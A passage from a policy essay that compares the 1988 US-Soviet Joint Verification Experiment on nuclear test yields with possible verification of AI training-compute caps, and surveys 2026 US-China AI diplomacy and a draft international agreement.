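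The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the limit, and the readings were within the 30 percent uncertainty that the United States had claimed for the method at Soviet sites. But the department claimed the method was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada. Lamb calculated that if this was correct and the yield was 140 kt, the chance of one reading above 150 and another above 160 was about 1 in 300. His calculation treats the two errors as independent, but both cables were in much the same rock, so a shared error seems more likely than bad luck.

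The result undercut the American position, because the method that US officials had dismissed as inadequate matched the planned yield and the method they wanted the Soviet Union to accept did not. However, one explosion cannot establish which method is better.

The Kazakh explosion could have added a second comparison, but the US government refused to release its yield. Van der Vink and Paine cite testimony that the Soviet Union had given permission to release it. Two American groups sued for the figure but had not obtained it when the case ended, after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. A seismic station in Norway had also recorded four of them, and the seismic estimates for those four were all within 30 percent of the published yields. This small sample suggests that seismology with a calibrated test site was about as accurate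 as the cables.

### The 1990 protocol

The protocol of June 1990 made the cable method a permanent right, with different rules according to the planned yield of each test.

| Planned yield | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 35 kt | Monitor from outside the country |
| Above 35 kt | Also inspect the site |
| Above 50 kt | Also use hydrodynamic measurement |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that the protocol also provides for seismic monitoring of tests above 50 kt.

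Practical limits help explain why hydrodynamic measurement is used only at high yields. Lamb writes that for an explosion of 1 to 10 kt, the cable would have to be within 2 to 5 metres of the device, which was at or beyond the limits of drilling at the time. He thought the method could not reliably monitor a limit below several tens of kilotons.

The testing country declares the planned yield, so it could in principle declare 30 kt, keep the inspectors away and fire 200 kt. But distant seismic stations could expose so large a lie with even a rough estimate, so inspectors could skip tests declared below about a quarter of the limit. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, inspections begin at 10^22 FLOP, one-hundredth of the cap on training. No existing instrument can estimate the size of a training run from another continent, so AI inspectors would have much less reason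 to trust a low declaration.

The United States never used its new rights on a Soviet test. The last one took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

### What did the experiment achieve?

Many participants thought meeting each other mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, which quotes him, credits the experiment with building the confidence that made ratification possible. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021), an article on reviving such cooperation, describes the experiment as the start of decades of joint work between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

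The experiment also settled practical questions. Ten weeks of drilling and preparation would give foreign visitors time to observe a test site closely. The cables could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about the weapon's design, so American engineers had built their recording equipment to avoid measuring it. By the time the negotiators wrote the protocol, each side's weapons establishment had hosted the other's scientists and equipment.

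Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that the Reagan administration promoted buried cables partly because they could not catch a secret test and so would have no use under a complete ban, which the administration opposed. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Defense Department, writing in 1988 that people in the government regarded the method's limitations "as virtues". Gaffney explained that the more time negotiators spent on the method, the easier it would be to resist demands for a complete ban.

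A joint programme better suited to a complete ban was already under way. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve more stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan, while complaining that seismologists lacked data from Soviet territory. It also chose not to collect seismic data near the 1988 Kazakh explosion.

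This is strong evidence about motives but weaker evidence that the experiment delayed a ban. An administration that did not want a ban would hardly have signed one in 1988, even if the cables had never existed. By September 1992 both countries had stopped testing anyway. The diversion probably resulted in less seismic data and used up a few years of negotiating effort.

The experiment's clearest contribution was to turn a general demand for on-site measurement into procedures that both sides had carried out. It did not prove the cables more accurate, although doubts about accuracy had held the treaty up in the Senate. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, but the experiment's supporters also claim too much when they say it caused ratification. Relations were improving quickly for other reasons, and Lab-to-Lab calls the experiment a product of that thaw.

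### Pilots and talks on AI

Others besides Daley want joint tests of monitoring equipment for AI. Shih and colleagues, whose group includes Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how to develop verification methods that the US and China would both trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* names the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. It also reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

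Amodo is a hardware firm, so it has a commercial interest in verification. It is building a pilot system around a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with re-running part of the work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test cluster of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

Neither pilot is a joint project between governments, and both have narrower immediate aims than enforcing a cap. Amodo gives three examples of claims such systems might verify: that a group of chips is running only finished models, that it is running a particular approved model, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Verifying the third comes close to measuring a run's total FLOP, but inspectors would still need to know they had seen the whole run.

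Diplomacy on AI is at an earlier stage than nuclear diplomacy was before the joint experiment. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official summaries that mention only exchanging views on risks and benefits. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had wanted the September meeting to start creating more time for work on controlling AI.

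On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Comparing testing methods could lead to joint technical work, but none of these announcements covers measuring the other country's training runs.

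In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union already had a signed limit, which both had promised eleven years earlier to observe. An AI trial now would have to come before any limit. Mayhew gives a good reason not to wait for one, which is that verification methods can take longer to develop than political interest lasts. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way to verify, without revealing secrets about the material, that it had left weapons programmes. American and Russian scientists did not demonstrate a prototype that satisfied their security officials until 2010, long after political interest had gone.

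### A trial with two training runs

A comparable AI trial could use two declared training runs, one in each country. Each host would train a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of public text. By the approximation used earlier, each run would take

6 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The training run would take about nine days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed. It would cost around $300,000, based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. The model would be far behind the frontier, so neither side would gain much from it.

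The main weakness of the 1988 experiment was that it had no independent figure for the yield. The trial could avoid this because both sides would have the training code and could count its operations in advance. The host would draw the exact number of tokens at random, and the visitors would submit their estimates before learning it. The host might also run a hidden second job, again chosen at random, on some of the chips to see whether the visitors noticed.

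Both teams would measure both runs with every method they had, including power meters, network taps and repeated samples of the training. They should also try the least intrusive methods, such as estimating the total from the site's electricity supply. Kearsarge shows that the instrument closest to the event may not be the most accurate.

**Error.** For each method, the teams would record the ratio of the estimate to the true total. If a method has a random uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, a single run can reveal a bias only if it is larger than about 30 percent. Averaging ten runs would reduce the uncertainty to

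1.3^(1/√10) ≈ 1.09

and so reveal a bias of about 9 percent. Ten runs in each country would cost about $6 million, so repetition is much more practical than it was with nuclear explosions. The Chinese runs should use Chinese chips, because a power meter calibrated on Nvidia hardware may misread them, as the Nevada formula misread explosions in Kazakh rock.

To test whether the measurements leaked information, the host would choose ten facts to keep secret before each run, such as the mix of training data, how often chips failed, or what other customers were doing in the same building. Afterwards, the host's own experts would try to work out these facts from a copy of everything the visitors had recorded. If they recovered six of the ten, the engineers would have to redesign the equipment. Recovering only a few would be less conclusive, since a rival might have better tools later.

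The governments should agree beforehand to publish the errors, though perhaps not the details of the leaks. They should also set a date for using the results in a draft protocol. Otherwise a government or company that opposed any limit could keep calling for further trials, much as Gaffney described.

### The runs that nobody declares

Even perfect results would apply only to runs that the host chose to reveal. The visitors would know the building, the start date and the number of chips. They could confirm that a declared run used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but they would learn nothing about a hidden cluster in another province. The 1988 experiment had the same limitation, but distant seismic stations covered the rest of the Soviet Union and could detect any undeclared explosion near 150 kt. An AI agreement would have to rely on chip registers, satellites and informants, which provide much less complete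 coverage.

The trial would also be a poor test of how well the equipment works against a host determined to cheat. A hidden job chosen at random is easier to catch than one a government has spent a year disguising. A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP is also less than a thousandth the size of Grok 4's, so methods that worked on it might fail in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

A separate exercise could test the search for hidden sites. Each country would set up ten clusters of 1,000 chips in unremarkable buildings, and the other would try to find them. If the searchers found nine of the ten, a government with a single secret cluster might still expect about a one in ten chance of keeping it hidden. One cluster of that size could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Intelligence agencies might refuse to take part, or search less well than they could, because each success would reveal their methods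 to the other side.

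## Does an agreement between two superpowers fit many firms and states?

The yield limit and the joint experiment of 1988 each needed the consent of only two governments. A cap on AI training would also have to restrain private companies, and it could fail if one capable country did not join.

### What made the 1974 bargain simple

By the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, and neither could expect to get far ahead of the other by refusing a limit. Their governments owned every device they tested, so a president or general secretary who accepted a 150 kt limit could order the weapons laboratories to comply. Nobody sold nuclear tests, and each side knew where to look for the other's tests.

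AI training differs on every one of these points.

| | Nuclear tests in 1974 | AI training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Two governments' weapons programmes | Mostly private companies, plus some universities and public institutes |
| Where | A few designated test sites | Data centres in many countries |
| Market | None | Companies sell access to models and rent out chips |
| Balance of power | Rough equality | An American lead, largest in chips |
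| Finished product | Stays with the government | Anyone can copy a published model |

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further without asking the developer or any government. Nuclear testing has no equivalent. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP and leaves groups of up to sixteen H100s unregistered. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach that cap in about six months.

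Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to stop developers from publishing open models soon. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that almost all Chinese models are open and that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attack on its competitiveness. The Trump administration also encourages open models, for their "geostrategic value".

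### The countries outside the nuclear limit

Britain did not sign the 1974 treaty but was in practice bound by it. The British tested their devices in Nevada, and Article I covers any weapon test at a place under a party's jurisdiction or control. A cap on training runs with the same rule would cover a foreign company that rents chips in an American data centre.

The 150 kt limit did not bind China, which exploded a device of about 4,000 kt in the atmosphere in November 1976, less than eight months after the limit took effect. China's largest underground test, in May 1992, yielded roughly 660 kt by a common estimate. France moved its tests underground in 1975, and no later French test is known to have exceeded 150 kt.

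Until the end of 1990 the limit depended on a declaration by each superpower, which it could have withdrawn at any time. China's testing did not lead either of them to do so. China had at most a few hundred warheads, and it learned from its 4,000 kt test something the superpowers had known since the 1950s. Both could tolerate an outsider that was catching up in a kind of weapon they no longer much wanted to improve.

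A training cap could not tolerate outsiders so easily. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear powers, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. They think four such exceptions would be too many for an agreement on superintelligence, because a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If the danger grows gradually with the size of the model, a small outsider matters less, and an AI cap could survive some holdouts as the nuclear cap did.

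### How many developers could exceed a cap?

The answer depends mostly on where the cap is set. The table assumes a 100-day run on H100s at 40 percent of their full 16-bit speed, with costs scaled up from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP. Except in the bottom row, the last column is a rough judgement based on cost and hardware.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Cost | Organisations that could probably do it |
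|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 300 | $1 million | Hundreds, in dozens of countries |
| 10^25 | 3,000 | $10 million | Several dozen, in perhaps ten countries |
| 10^26 | 30,000 | $100 million | Two dozen at most, nearly all in the United States and China |

The figure of two dozen comes from China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that counts the organisations in the United States and China that have frontier chips and models. It names the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The essay argues that governments can still regulate a group this small because they can summon each chief executive by name. It contrasts this group with the roughly 50,000 exporters that stood in the way of American trade restrictions in 2019.

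That argument works for a cap of 10^26 FLOP but not for one of 10^24, because developers outside the two countries have already passed 10^24. By the usual approximation, training the Falcon 180B model from Abu Dhabi took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and a national computing centre released in 2025, took about 6.3 × 10^24. France's Mistral has probably exceeded 10^25. The cap that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore need the cooperation of many countries from the start, including some with no ambition to lead in AI.

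### How far ahead is the United States?

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The gap may have narrowed since. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the American frontier. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

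American officials describe a much larger lead, but partly in making chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, AsiaOne reports. Both descriptions can be true, because Chinese developers can buy some American chips, rent others abroad and learn from American models.

The newsletter writer mtslive argues in *America First* that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. If Chinese companies mainly follow American ones, an American pause would slow them too. But in Gan's model, the follower still catches up within a year.

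For a compute cap, the gap in chips matters more than the gap in models. Under a cap, extra chips would let the United States train more models but not larger ones, so its advantage would shrink to any lead it had in methods and data. A treaty that also froze methods would reduce that remaining advantage too.

### Binding companies through governments

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments, not companies, sign the agreement. Each government promises not to exceed the limits or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so, then passes laws to enforce this. The United States has passed such laws for other treaties. A 1998 law made American firms follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

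Large data centres could stay in private hands, with inspectors inside them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds that inspectors could work beside a laboratory's staff and question them about their projects. China might need fewer new institutions than the United States, since its regulators already require companies to register and test their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

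Many companies would rather have a rule that binds their competitors than slow down alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down by itself.

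In 1974 the American weapons agencies disliked any new limit and pushed the yield threshold up. The AI companies' leaders have been more willing to accept limits, at least in public, though they asked for tools to slow development and not for a particular cap. Their support might weaken once a draft agreement set a cap too low for their next model.

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the state legislators who led the drafting of three AI laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington. Such a pact could start faster than a treaty. But a developer that refused to join, or a Chinese competitor, could go on training larger models, and the members would then have little reason to keep holding back.

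### A council of two

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the executive council can act only if both its initial members, the United States and China, agree. Other countries may join the agreement and attend some of the council's discussions, but they cannot vote unless the council expands.

A small council can decide quickly, and its membership reflects who owns the chips. But France, Britain or India would have to accept limits on their companies that Washington and Beijing could change without them. The authors expect militarily and economically strong countries to join only if it suits their interests. They leave the council's final membership to negotiation, though each new member would bring another veto.

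The vetoes also weaken inspections. A country that suspects a secret site in another can request a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's order, and each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But both council members must consent to the order, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence about the other, as the superpowers relied on distant seismic stations.

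The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. That is still long enough, on the authors' assumptions about chip speed, for a cluster of 10,000 H100s to complete four runs of 10^24 FLOP before the answer is due.

### Pressure on countries that stay out

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the main reward for joining is access to chips. The technical authority would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else. The rule for chipmaking machines would be stricter, since a country could join, build factories and then leave. Both council members would have to consent to sales of those machines, and they could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips.

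This gives Washington a problem with China, its partner, as well as with outsiders. The United States currently limits China to Nvidia's second-tier H200, and in mid-November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. The draft does not force any country to sell chips, but China would probably expect better access to them in return for letting inspectors into its data centres.

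Taiwan, the main maker of advanced AI chips, is harder to include because China claims it as its territory. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

If a country refused to join and began a prohibited project, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets or deny visas. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member may take such action on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the rules, but this promise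 does not bind countries outside the agreement.

The 1974 treaty did not authorise attacks in response to suspected violations. This was fortunate, because American officials long accused the Soviet Union of violations on the basis of biased estimates. The AI draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits aims at superintelligence, so a similar error in estimating a rival's training compute could be used to justify an attack on a member as well as an outsider. Scher and colleagues require the response to be necessary and proportionate, but the country that made the error would be the first to judge whether its response met those conditions.

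### Why would the leader accept a limit?

A country that expects to stay ahead seems to have little reason to give up its advantage. Trump made this argument on 26 September, a day after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended. He said the United States was "leading by a lot" and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera report. The inspections that Daley worries about would also harm the leader more, since it has more secrets to lose.

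The usual reply is that winning is worth little if nobody can control the result. The Center for American Progress argues that AI could soon outstrip people's ability to understand and control it, and that both countries need time to prevent this. Fear of a shared disaster could then motivate an agreement, as equality between the superpowers did in 1974.

A simple calculation shows how much fear would be needed. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a country, losing it 0, and a reliable cap 0.5. A race has a chance q of ending in a loss of control, which is worth −L. If that does not happen, the country wins with probability p. Racing is then worth

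(1 − q) × p − q × L

A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning, who considers a loss of control no worse than losing the race (L = 0), prefers the cap only if q is above 44 percent. If the leader considers a loss of control far worse (L = 9), q only has to be just over 4 percent. A follower with a 10 percent chance of winning prefers the cap even when q is zero.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the two countries need not be equally afraid. The leader will accept a cap only if it believes the danger is real and much worse than defeat, while the follower may want one just to avoid losing. This gives the leader reason to be suspicious, because a rival that warns about safety may only be trying to catch up. The calculation also assumes that the cap works. If the leader expects the follower to cheat, a cap is worth less than 0.5 to the leader, and it must fear the danger more to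 accept one.

Writers for Lawfare offer a different reason to avoid a race, which is that the country that comes second could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with overwhelming AI-powered forces. That should worry China more than a government confident of winning, so it would influence Washington mainly if the American lead began to look temporary.

### The proposal to slow down and Trump's answer

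On 12 September 2026 Amodei said the AI industry should slow its development so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A few days earlier, Pachocki of OpenAI had written that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

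Trump answered the next day during a trip to Ireland. He accepted that there could be some "guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins." On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears of disaster to other supposed hoaxes. In the calculation above, he was treating p as high and q as close to zero, which leaves no reason to accept a cap.

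Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump's allies also dismissed the companies' warnings as self-serving and that Congress was divided. She considered major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that even the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit covering both countries might not be achievable.

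### What China has said

Xi has spoken more favourably about safety than Trump, but in general terms. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for countries to set up laws, monitoring and early-warning systems, Xiao reports. In September he promoted a Chinese-led network of open-source AI for developing countries at a summit in New Delhi, which would spread capable models more widely. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

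None of this is an offer to cap training. Xiao writes that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for its talks with Washington, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda. Her suggestions include contact points for AI emergencies, shared testing methods and cooperation against criminals and terrorists, but not a limit on model size.

She also describes how distrust had spread to safety. Washington considered sanctions on Chinese AI companies and extra security reviews of their models. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

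### A dialogue without a limit

Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. Their governments had last discussed AI formally in Geneva in May 2024, when the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

China and the US held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to another round in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

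Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". It was probably easier to reach because it did not require either country to give up a better model or a larger data centre, as a compute cap would. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business appears to be tariffs.

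MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should aim for "parallel" action rather than an arms-control deal. Under this idea, which they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. Neither makes its restraint depend on a concession from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider limits on releasing models only after trust had grown, and would keep export controls out of the talks.

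Parallel limits avoid the hardest questions about vetoes and inspections, but they can only produce restraint that each government already wants. The two superpowers also declared their limits separately in 1976, but they had already negotiated a shared number, and each could monitor the other's test sites from abroad. Parallel limits on AI training would have to start without an agreed number or a way to monitor compliance from abroad, and the government in the lead has said that it does not want to slow down.
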